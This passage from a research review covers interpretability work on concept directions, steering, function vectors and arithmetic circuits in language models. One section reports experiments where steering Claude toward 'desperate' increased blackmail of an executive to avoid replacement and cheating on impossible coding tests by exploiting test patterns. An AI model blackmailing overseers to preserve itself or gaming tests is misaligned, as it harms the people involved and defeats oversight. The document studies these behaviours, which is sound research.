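The resulting directions are arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. They differ most along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant, which correlated with human ratings at 0.81 across the 45 emotions that had them. A second axis, from low to high intensity, had a correlation of 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, since even simple word vectors might show a similar pattern. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis on an open model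 without assistant training. The pleasantness axis appeared again, with a correlation of 0.72. The intensity axis appeared only in late layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

### Tracking the situation

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the directions track more than emotional words by writing prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user says they took either 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol, which is safe, or 8,000, which is life-threatening. The user reports feeling great, says the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. Early layers showed no systematic difference between the doses. In later layers, the "terrified" direction was more active for the larger dose, especially just before Claude's reply. The user's words are cheerful in both versions, so a direction that tracked only emotional words would not have responded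 to the change in dose.

Negation gave a similar result. In early layers, the direction for an emotion was about equally active at the emotion word whether the user said they had the feeling or said they didn't. By the late layers, its activity had fallen almost to zero when the user said they didn't have the feeling.

Hollowell's replication is also evidence that these directions don't just detect words. Even when a text contained the emotion word, the direction was most active on that word only 6.1% of the time. But at least 52% of the directions were most active on tokens with no conceptual content of their own, so where a direction is most active can be a poor guide to what it represents.

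Claude also represents whose emotion it is. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other person's. Neither set was specific to Claude or the user, and both appeared in dialogues between other characters. Claude can therefore apply the same concept of anger to different people, a modest form of reuse.

### Steering preferences

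The researchers next tested whether the directions affect Claude's choices. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked Claude to choose one from each possible pair. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" direction more tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

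They then steered half of the activities and left the other half unchanged as a control. They added an emotion direction only at the tokens describing a steered activity, at a strength of 0.5, meaning half the average length of an activation at that layer. "Blissful" raised the scores of steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen over a rival half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

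Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation between each direction's activity and Claude's preferences (r = 0.85). Much of this pattern reflects how pleasant each emotion is, so the experiment provides less evidence about the differences between emotions such as bliss and pride.

The strengthening was also large enough to affect Claude's understanding of the activities. When the researchers strengthened "blissful" at 0.1 and asked Claude to describe defrauding elderly people, it still refused. At 0.3 it called the fraud delightful and heartwarming, and at 0.5 it no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in preferences may therefore have come from Claude misunderstanding the activities.

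### Steering blackmail and cheating

Much smaller increases in a concept's strength changed Claude's behaviour. In one test, Claude plays an AI email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The test used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

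They also gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task required code that added up a list of numbers impossibly fast. Claude could admit that this was impossible, or cheat with a shortcut that worked only on lists like those in the tests.

| Steering at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail in one scenario | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
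| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to 70% as the strength of "desperate" increased from −0.1 to 0.1. Increasing "calm" over the same range reduced cheating from about 65% to 10%.

Steering with other emotions provided a comparison, because it changed the activations by the same amount. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so neither the size of the change nor the unpleasantness of the emotion explains the effect of "desperate". Weak steering with "angry" increased blackmail, but under strong steering Claude sometimes exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. A general weakening of Claude's restraint would not obviously produce such different results.

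Some evidence suggests that the "desperate" direction also matters without steering. The researchers ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each. The versions that led to more blackmail tended to activate "desperate" more and "calm" less, even before Claude began its reply.

### More than likelier words

Steering with these directions does make related words more likely. The top words the logit lens gave for the "desperate" direction included "urgent" and "bankrupt". The objection is also a plausible explanation for the blackmail results. The researchers steered Claude throughout its written reasoning, which became increasingly frantic. After writing that it was about to be destroyed, Claude may simply have continued the story the way such stories tend to go.

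The objection is weaker for the preference experiment, where Claude could answer only "A" or "B", and neither letter has anything to do with bliss. The researchers also did not steer the token from which Claude predicted its answer, so the edit could not directly raise the score of either letter. Attention had to carry its effect from the description of the activity to the choice. Even if the edit works like inserting the word "blissful" into the description, Claude would still have to treat that description as a reason to choose the activity, which takes more than repeating related words.

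The cheating results are also hard to explain this way. In Sofroniew and colleagues' example from the list task, steering towards "desperate" left no visible sign of emotion in Claude's reasoning. Claude examined the tests, noticed a pattern in the lists and wrote code to exploit it. Steering away from "calm" did leave visible signs. Claude had outbursts in capital letters and openly asked whether it was supposed to cheat. So the "desperate" direction can affect what Claude does without making its text sound desperate.

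The researchers built another set of directions from dialogues in which a character hides an emotion, such as someone who is desperate after losing a promotion but stays outwardly calm. In a logit lens analysis, these directions also promoted words for the hidden emotion, but steering with them had little or no effect on blackmail. This suggests that promoting emotional words is not enough to cause blackmail. In other tests, steering with these directions made characters deny the emotion, as when a man facing a death threat insisted that he was not afraid.

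### Emotion or situation

The label "desperate" may still be wrong, since the direction could represent running out of options rather than how a person feels about it. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method cannot separate an emotion from the situations that tend to go with it. Characters in stories about desperation are usually running out of options, and so is an assistant with seven minutes left before a shutdown.

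Sofroniew and colleagues checked whether the directions carried details of the stories. They steered Claude while asking it what had just happened. Claude replied that the conversation had only just begun, and did not invent events from the stories. This rules out fairly specific story content, but the directions could still carry a general type of situation.

Either reading would be evidence of abstraction, because having no options left is as abstract as desperation, and Claude would have to recognise it in both an office email and a failed software test. The difference matters more to anyone who wants to use the directions to monitor a model's emotions.

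None of these experiments shows that Claude feels anything. The directions come from stories about invented characters, and they are active for the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as in Claude's own replies. The researchers also found no sign of a lasting mood, since the directions mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the next few words. They use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour like that of someone feeling an emotion, driven by a representation of the emotion concept, which a model could have without experiencing anything.

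### Directions from a few hundred examples

Researchers can find directions for many concepts besides emotions. Beaglehole and colleagues developed a general method for doing this, and published an expanded study in *Science* in February 2026. They looked for 512 concepts, including fears, moods, areas of expertise, famous people and fondness for particular places. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding each direction took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

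The method trains a classifier f to tell whether a concept is present in an activation x. Unlike a linear probe, the classifier can learn curved boundaries. Its gradient, ∇f(x), shows which small change to the activation would most affect its answer. The researchers combine the gradients from n examples into a matrix,

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

use M to train a better classifier, and repeat. The direction to which the final classifier is most sensitive, the top eigenvector of M, becomes the concept direction. They find one for each layer and steer by adding them during a run.

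MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes a direction for "conspiracy theorist", found with 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. Strengthening it made a model explain a famous photograph of the Earth as a conspiracy theorist would. Adding the directions for dishonesty and Shakespearean English together made a model give dishonest answers in Shakespearean style. This suggests that a model can store some concepts as parts that combine, without a separate direction for every combination.

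The researchers also found that directions transferred between languages, and they steered models in Chinese and Hindi as well as English. *From Stories to Features* (2026) derived directions for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts from stories in five languages. The part specific to Mandarin was only 9–12% as long as the average direction for all five. Directions can also extend to languages that weren't used to find them. In Qwen3-8B, 376 of the directions promoted tokens in scripts that appeared in none of the stories, and 144 of those had examples that matched the concept.

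But the *Science* study's examples make its directions harder to interpret than those from the emotion stories. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) describes the study's prompts for a fear of marriage, which were instructions to play someone with that fear. The direction may therefore represent an instruction to play a role, and steering with it may do little more than repeat the instruction. Steering can also be unreliable. On the same 512 concepts, Davarmanesh and colleagues raised the success rate from 49% to 78% just by changing which tokens the activations came from.

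### Concepts along a curve

All these methods represent a concept as a straight direction, which suits concepts that can be stronger or weaker but works less well for the days of the week, because several models arrange them in a circle. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in May 2026, studied this circle in Llama 3.1 8B, where the days appear in calendar order. It used questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday.

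This matters for steering because a straight line between two days leaves the circle. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 10, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 2.2 from the centre, far from every day. The midpoint of the route around the circle would lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. When Goodfire moved the activation around the circle from Monday to Friday, Llama's most likely answer changed to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and finally Friday. When Goodfire moved it along the straight line, Llama predicted tokens that were not days.

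The circle shows which days are neighbours, which a list of seven unrelated directions would not. Goodfire points out that this information probably comes from ordinary text, in which "Monday" appears more often with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" than with other days. The circle could therefore be just a summary of word statistics. Goodfire's paper *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) partly addresses this objection with an artificial task. The model had to learn the layout of a grid from the prompt, so word statistics from training could not have supplied it. Steering along the curve moved the model's predictions smoothly through neighbouring locations, while steering in a straight line made them jump from one end to the other.

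The exact shape is still in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) also found the weekdays in calendar order, but its title rejects the ring as a description. Its steering formula shows how the curved and straight methods are related. If a is the activation, c_s the average for the current day and σ(u) a chosen point on the curve, the new activation is

a + σ(u) − c_s.

When σ(u) is the average for another day, this is the ordinary difference of averages. The two methods then end at the same point and differ only in the path they take to it. A concept swap that replaces one day with another can therefore work even if the days lie on a curve.

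Straight paths may be enough for many concepts. *PersonaManifold* (2026) found that curved and straight paths between personalities were nearly the same for some pairs but differed greatly for others. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that, in a small Llama model, the best steering direction depended more clearly on the starting activation for behaviours such as power-seeking than for traits such as sadness and excitement. This may be one reason straight directions worked so well for emotions in Claude.

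## Rules inferred from examples in the prompt

A concept can be a rule that relates one word to another, such as "give the opposite", as well as something a text can be about, such as a landmark or an emotion. A language model can often work out such a rule from a few examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it will usually continue with "dirty". Researchers call this in-context learning because the model gets the rule from the prompt while its weights stay the same.

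The word "opposite" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the model may have to represent the relation itself. But it could also compare "clean" with each example separately and produce a fitting answer without forming a general rule. One test is to remove the examples and insert only what the model had computed from them.

### A vector in place of the examples

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". They saved the activation at the last arrow, but first replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", because the activation might otherwise contain the answer. They then ran the model on just "Corn →" and overwrote the activation at the arrow, in a middle layer, with the saved one, which they call a task vector. Because this prompt had no examples, the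 model could get the rule only from the task vector.

They tried 18 tasks in seven models, including translation, plurals and capital cities. With a task vector, the models kept 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10–20% when they had neither examples nor a vector. The researchers also left examples of one rule in the prompt and inserted the vector for another. The model mostly followed the vector. For instance, when the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

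A whole activation contains much besides the rule. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts that matter among the attention heads, the separate units within each layer that copy information from earlier tokens. They shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that "hot" might go with "small" and no rule remained. Then they replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same rule, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, they kept the ten heads with the largest effect across all tasks. The function vector for a rule is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

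v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀.

They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The figures are averages over six tasks and cover only words the model gets right after ten proper examples, so they show how much of an existing ability the vector can bring out. Adding the average of the whole activation raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples to only 9.5%, so selecting the heads made a large difference.

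The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. The English-to-French vector sometimes made the model continue the whole sentence in French, although the examples had translated only single words. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a 2025 study of newer models, found that effective vectors appear mainly at the colons just before an answer.

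### A rule or a list of likely answers

Adding an antonym vector v cannot by itself turn words into their opposites. If it turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding v twice would change nothing, so v would be zero. Later layers must therefore help compute the antonym, which fits the finding by Todd and colleagues that the vectors have little effect when added in late layers.

The vector might still work only by making certain answers more likely. The logit lens shows that the country-to-capital vector promotes "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test this, the researchers built new vectors that promoted the same 100 top tokens to the same degree. With these vectors, accuracy fell from 83% to 58% for capitals and from 48% to 5% for antonyms, so for most rules the original vector must contain information beyond which tokens to promote.

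*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found stronger evidence of this in six models. Some vectors that produced the right answer over 90% of the time promoted no recognisable set of words. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the logit lens hardly ever found the right answer in the model's unsteered activations.

Some function vectors can also be combined. Given a list of countries, a model can name the first or last country, or the capital of either. Todd and colleagues computed

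(capital of the first) − (copy the first) + (copy the last),

which ought to give the capital of the last. GPT-J got 60% of these right with the combined vector, and only 32% with ten real examples. The same arithmetic failed for antonyms (7%) and translation into French (6%), so only some rules come apart in this way.

A task vector may represent something less abstract than a rule. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it works like a single representative example, combining the ones in the prompt. If so, the model would still have to infer the rule from the vector, much as it would from an example such as "hot → cold".

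### Variables in place of words

Words like "hot" and "cold" often occur together in text, so associations between them may help a model. Yang, Campbell and colleagues removed this help by making patterns from random tokens in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In an A-B-A pattern the third token repeats the first, and in an A-B-B pattern it repeats the second. Gary Marcus and his colleagues used patterns like these in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

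A prompt might contain "lamp river lamp", then "cloud stone cloud", then "fish paper". The right continuation is "fish", and Llama 3 70B completed 95% of such prompts correctly. The researchers propose that it does so in three stages:

1. At the third token of each example, "symbol abstraction heads" in early layers attend to the earlier token that matches it. They copy that token's place in the example and not its identity, so "lamp" and "cloud" both become A.
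2. At the end of the prompt, "symbolic induction heads" in middle layers attend to the third place in each example and predict that A comes next.
3. "Retrieval heads" in later layers attend to whichever token is A in the unfinished example, and the model outputs "fish".

To test the first two stages, they used a second prompt with the other rule: "river lamp lamp", "stone cloud cloud", "paper fish". The answer is again "fish". They copied the outputs of individual heads from this prompt into the first one. If a head carried only the answer, nothing should change, because both prompts have the same answer. If it carried the variable, the model should apply A-B-B to "fish paper" and move towards "paper", which is the right answer to neither prompt. They measured the effect as

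s = (score of "paper" − score of "fish") after patching − the same difference before patching.

A few heads had large effects, in the layers and at the tokens that the three-stage account predicts. For retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the last two tokens, so that only the answer differed.

Removing the heads with the highest scores quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The researchers had to remove almost all the low-scoring heads from the same layers to have the same effect. The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (r = 0.82), but had little in common with ordinary induction heads (r = 0.13), which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it.

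Yang and colleagues consider their findings "strikingly at odds" with describing language models as stochastic parrots. They acknowledge that the variables are not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs retained some information about the particular tokens.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, measured how much patching these heads changes smaller models' answers. After one A-B-A example, Gemma 2 2B answered correctly 17% of the time. Copying in the outputs of all three kinds of head from a ten-example prompt raised this to 88%.

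The mechanism also worked without examples. Given only two tokens, such as "fish paper", the model produced "fish" 56% of the time when the copied outputs came from an A-B-A prompt, and "paper" 73% of the time when they came from an A-B-B prompt. Without patching, it did so 1% and 8% of the time. The copied outputs could have included the answer itself, because the prompts with examples ended in the same two tokens. But patching only the retrieval heads, which should carry the answer, produced the A-B-A answer just 18% of the time. Wessel concludes that examples strengthen a mechanism already in the weights.

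Wessel also copied the middle-stage outputs from prompts that shared no tokens with the target. In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked as well as copying from matching prompts. In Gemma it had about two-thirds of the effect on A-B-A, and in Qwen 3 4B about half. The representation of the rule is therefore independent of the tokens in Llama, but only partly independent in Gemma and Qwen.

These experiments are evidence against the conjecture that a vector acts like one ordinary example. Gemma scored 86% on A-B-A with a function vector and no examples, compared with 17% with one real example, although Wessel had multiplied the vector by 25. When she also removed the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13%, so the vector supplies the rule but other parts of the model have to apply it.

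The rule works for any token, unlike a habit tied to particular words, even though it could fairly be described as copying a token.

*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) extends this kind of evidence to models that also take images. Disabling the three attention heads in Gemma 4 26B that mattered most for relations reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. It also lowered performance on Chollet's ARC puzzles more than disabling three random heads did. But when the damaged model could write out its reasoning before answering the original questions, it was right 100% of the time. So a model can need a mechanism to answer immediately, yet manage without it when it can work in text.

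### A subspace for concepts

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a task that requires ordinary knowledge as well as a rule, unlike patterns of random tokens. Each example pairs a description with a word, and the model must give the word for a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Llama 3.1 70B was right 75% of the time after one example and 88% after 24.

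From about the middle of the model's 80 layers, the activations for different things varied along a fairly stable set of directions, which the researchers call a conceptual subspace. A matrix P picks out the part of an activation that lies in this subspace. To patch only that part, they set the activation to

h_corrupted + P(h_clean − h_corrupted),

where the clean run had a proper prompt and the corrupted run had wrong descriptions, wrong words or a wrong final question. They then calculated how much of the lost log-probability the patch restored. If the right answer had a log-probability of −0.1 in the clean run, −5.1 in the corrupted run and −0.6 after patching, recovery would be 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

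| What the researchers corrupted | Highest recovery |
|---|---|
| Descriptions in the examples | 91% |
| Words in the examples | 88% |
| The final description | 98% |

Random subspaces of the same size restored much less. Removing the conceptual subspace reduced the log-probability of the right answer by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, which cuts the probability to below 37% of its original value. The model could often still answer, so other routes probably carry some of the information. Removing everything except the subspace left performance nearly normal until the final layers.

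These results show that the subspace matters, but they are less informative about abstraction than the A-B-A experiment is. In all three patching tests, the clean run was about to give the same answer that the researchers then measured. The patch may therefore have carried over the word "moon", or the concept of the moon, without any information about how to get from a description to a word. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using two prompts with the same answer.

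In a more useful test, Xu and colleagues took the difference between two concepts within the subspace under one set of examples, rotated it to fit the subspace under another set, and added it there. This changed the model's answer scores almost as much as patching within a single set did. The concepts therefore keep much the same relations to one another when the examples change. The effects were weaker in smaller models.

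### Logical form and content

In logic, the rule should not depend on the subject at all. Consider two arguments from Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*:

- All things that have fins live in the desert, and dolphins have fins, so dolphins live in the desert.
- All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers.

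The first argument is valid but has a false conclusion, while the second is invalid but has a true one. A model biased towards believable conclusions will misjudge both.

The researchers wrote an abstract version of each argument, with letters such as X and Y in place of the nouns, and saved the model's activations on both versions. They then trained small networks to predict the activation for an abstract argument from the activation for an ordinary one. When the model judged a new argument, they blended the prediction â into the activation a:

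(1 − α)a + αâ.

Each model's score is its accuracy multiplied by one minus the gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and belief agree and arguments where they conflict. A model with 80% accuracy and a gap of 30 points would score 56. Across six models, steering raised the average score in English from 58 to 97. The same networks, trained only on English, raised it from 48 to 86 in six other widely used languages, including Russian and Chinese, and from 52 to 68 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Models seem to share some information about whether an argument is valid across languages, just as they can share a word's concept.

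It is less clear that steering makes a model reason from form alone. If steering only put the model in the state it would be in when reading about X and Y, the model should do no better than it does on abstract arguments. But in English, all six models did better, by 4% to 17%. This is probably because the training targets were abstract arguments that the model had already judged correctly, each chosen to match the ordinary argument in validity. The small networks could therefore have learned to detect whether an argument is valid and insert the answer into the model.

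A related study, *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* (Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026), makes this step explicit. A probe first classifies the argument as valid or invalid, and that classification determines the steering. When the probe was right, moving the activation towards the average for that class produced the right answer nearly 100% of the time, but this shows only that the model can output a classification supplied to it.

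The same study also tried mapping ordinary arguments onto abstract ones, with very different results in different models:

- In Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy rose from 78% to 97% in English and from 65% to 84% across nine other languages. It also rose from 68% to 88% on reworded English arguments, so the effect did not depend on fixed phrases.
- In Mistral 7B, the mapping worked in English but not in other languages. Even when the probe was right, accuracy across the other languages was only 48%.
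- In Llama 3.1 8B, it failed in English too, where accuracy fell from 59% to 51%.

Researchers therefore can't use this method to find a separation between form and content in every model. In the models where steering does help, it also has a drawback consistent with its purpose. In the first study, steering reduced accuracy on a broad test of knowledge more for factual subjects, such as geography, than for subjects such as formal logic.

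### Vectors that change with the question format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) asked in *Causality ≠ Invariance* whether a rule's function vector stays the same when the question's format changes. They tested seven rules, including antonyms, causes and effects, and plurals, in two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Some prompts were open-ended, in English or another language, and others were multiple choice.

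Function vectors for the same rule were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by type of question instead of by rule. The average cosine similarity within a group was 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. So a function vector seems to represent something like "antonym in a multiple-choice question".

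The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs depend on the rule and not on the format. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were similar when two prompts shared a rule, whatever their format, and different otherwise. They summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get what they call a concept vector. In all four models, none of the top five heads for concept vectors were among the top five for function vectors.

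To compare how well the two kinds of vector steer, the researchers wrote prompts with three pairs of antonyms, followed by two translations into French and then a new word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and the antonym, "sweet", only 2%. They then added an antonym vector taken from prompts in one of three formats.

| Source of the antonym vector | Largest increase with a function vector | Largest increase with a concept vector |
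|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vectors transferred the format of the prompts they came from, even the bracket before a multiple-choice letter. The concept vectors had much the same effect whichever format they came from. In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English prompts made the model give the Spanish antonym, so they appear to encode "opposite" while the prompt determines the language.

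But concept vectors steer less strongly on average, and they do almost nothing in a prompt without examples. They can strengthen a rule that the prompt already suggests but cannot introduce one. Patching did not identify the heads that concept vectors are built from as causes of the right answer, even when Opiełka and colleagues copied activations between formats. It repeatedly identified some of the function-vector heads instead.

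Causing the right behaviour and being invariant are therefore different properties. Function vectors pass the actual-use test, one of the five tests of abstraction, but do poorly on the invariance test. Concept vectors pass the invariance test, but there is little sign that the model uses them in ordinary prompts. The researchers suggest that concept vectors may detect a rule that function vectors then carry out, or that they may belong to a backup route. Their experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities. If the model normally uses neither an invariant vector nor anything computed from one, it could still answer correctly in every format through separate, less abstract mechanisms.

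Other results make function vectors look less tied to format. Nadaf took vectors from one wording of a task, such as "The opposite of X is", and used them with another, such as "antonym(X) =". In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on antonyms, plurals and past tenses fell by less than 10 points. How closely two vectors aligned barely predicted whether one would work in the other's place, so perpendicular vectors can have similar effects. This weakens the argument from geometry, but it doesn't account for the French words and brackets. Nadaf's test was also easier, because every wording named the task and none was multiple choice.

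The same doubt applies to the A-B-A mechanism, because its middle stage uses largely the same heads as function vectors. Yang and colleagues changed the tokens but kept the prompt's layout fixed. Their variables are therefore mostly independent of the words that fill them, but might still depend on how the examples are laid out.

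## Addition and multi-step arithmetic

Addition seems a good test of whether language models learn abstract rules, because people can add any two numbers after learning one short procedure. When researchers examined the arithmetic in several open models, they found a large collection of partial rules rather than a single general one. These interventions have given more support than any others to sceptics of abstraction in language models.

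### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 billion to 70 billion weights. They gave the models bare problems such as "226 − 68 =" and required them to answer immediately, in a single token. Llama 3 8B, their main example, has a separate token for every number up to 1,000, so it reads "226" as one unit.

The researchers first patched whole components one at a time from the unrelated problem "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =", and measured how far the model's prediction moved from 158 towards 38. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer there. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all but the important components with averages, the model retained 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

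Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the total) were enough. The researchers plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem and used the logit lens to see which answers it promoted. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to an even first number, a particular pattern of digits, or two identical numbers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule, or heuristic.

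Neurons that each follow a crude rule can together give an exact answer to a subtraction problem, even though no single neuron subtracts. Suppose one neuron promotes every answer from 150 to 180, another promotes answers that end in 8, and a third promotes answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third. The model adds up the support from many neurons like these and outputs the number with the highest total.

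Nikankin and colleagues tested this account with two kinds of ablation:

- They removed all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. On problems to which the heuristic applied, accuracy fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%. It fell less on other problems.
- They worked out which heuristics applied to a particular problem and removed the neurons that matched them best. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. Removing as many important neurons at random did much less damage.

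The second experiment is the stronger evidence, because the researchers predicted from the heuristics alone which neurons each problem would depend on. The experiment gave the same result at every stage of Pythia's training they checked, so they found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics had replaced.

The model's mistakes also fit this account. On average, more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. Nikankin and colleagues had expected instead that too few heuristics might apply to the problems it got wrong. They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised table of answers. They add that people's methods depend on separating a number into digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

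The heuristics are also fairly specific to each operation. About 45% of the neurons important for one operation were not important for any other. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B, and these groups differed between addition and subtraction. In three of the layers it examined, the 50 highest-ranked neurons for the tens digit overlapped by at most 8% between the two operations.

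### Numbers on a helix

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a split between studies that find heuristics and studies that find something more like an algorithm. The best-known study of the second kind is Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two of the models in which Nikankin and colleagues had found heuristics, along with Llama 3.1 8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

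They found that the activation for a number contains a line and several circles. The position along the line tracks the number's size. On a circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position, and on a circle with period 2, even numbers are opposite odd ones. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix:

helix(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …].

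Here a is the number, T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix C maps the result into activation space.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they replaced the real activation for a number with the one the formula predicts. At its best layer, the predicted activation had 86% of the real activation's effect on the score of the correct sum, compared with 37% for a polynomial curve with as many terms at its own best layer. Removing the helix from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

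Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as on a clock. Each number turns a dial by some angle, and the two angles together point to the sum. For 36 + 59, the dials would work like this:

| Period of the dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
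| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9–14. MLPs in layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the rotation, so they know the inputs and outputs of this step but not how it works. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models. For multiplying by 1.5, the formula had only 66% of the real activation's effect.

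The two accounts partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that promotes answers ending in 5 looks like a heuristic by itself, but it could also be part of a dial. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that fit the dial account. Ablating them reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, whereas ablating all the other neurons in that layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow pointing to the right place on the dial.

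The groups also show why a model would need more than one dial. On the dial with period 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial with period 2, neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues ablated just the two neurons for odd and even, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd instead of even, or the reverse. The heuristics therefore seem to be more organised than the term "bag of heuristics" implies, at least for addition.

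### Two routes to 95

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one approximate and one exact. The sparse features on each path show how this works:

1. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
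2. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The two results combine. The numbers ending in 5 that are closest to 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer.

The exact path uses a memorised table for adding single digits, like the one people learn. But Claude doesn't carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 into the tens column. That step is unnecessary because the approximate path already provides the size of the answer.

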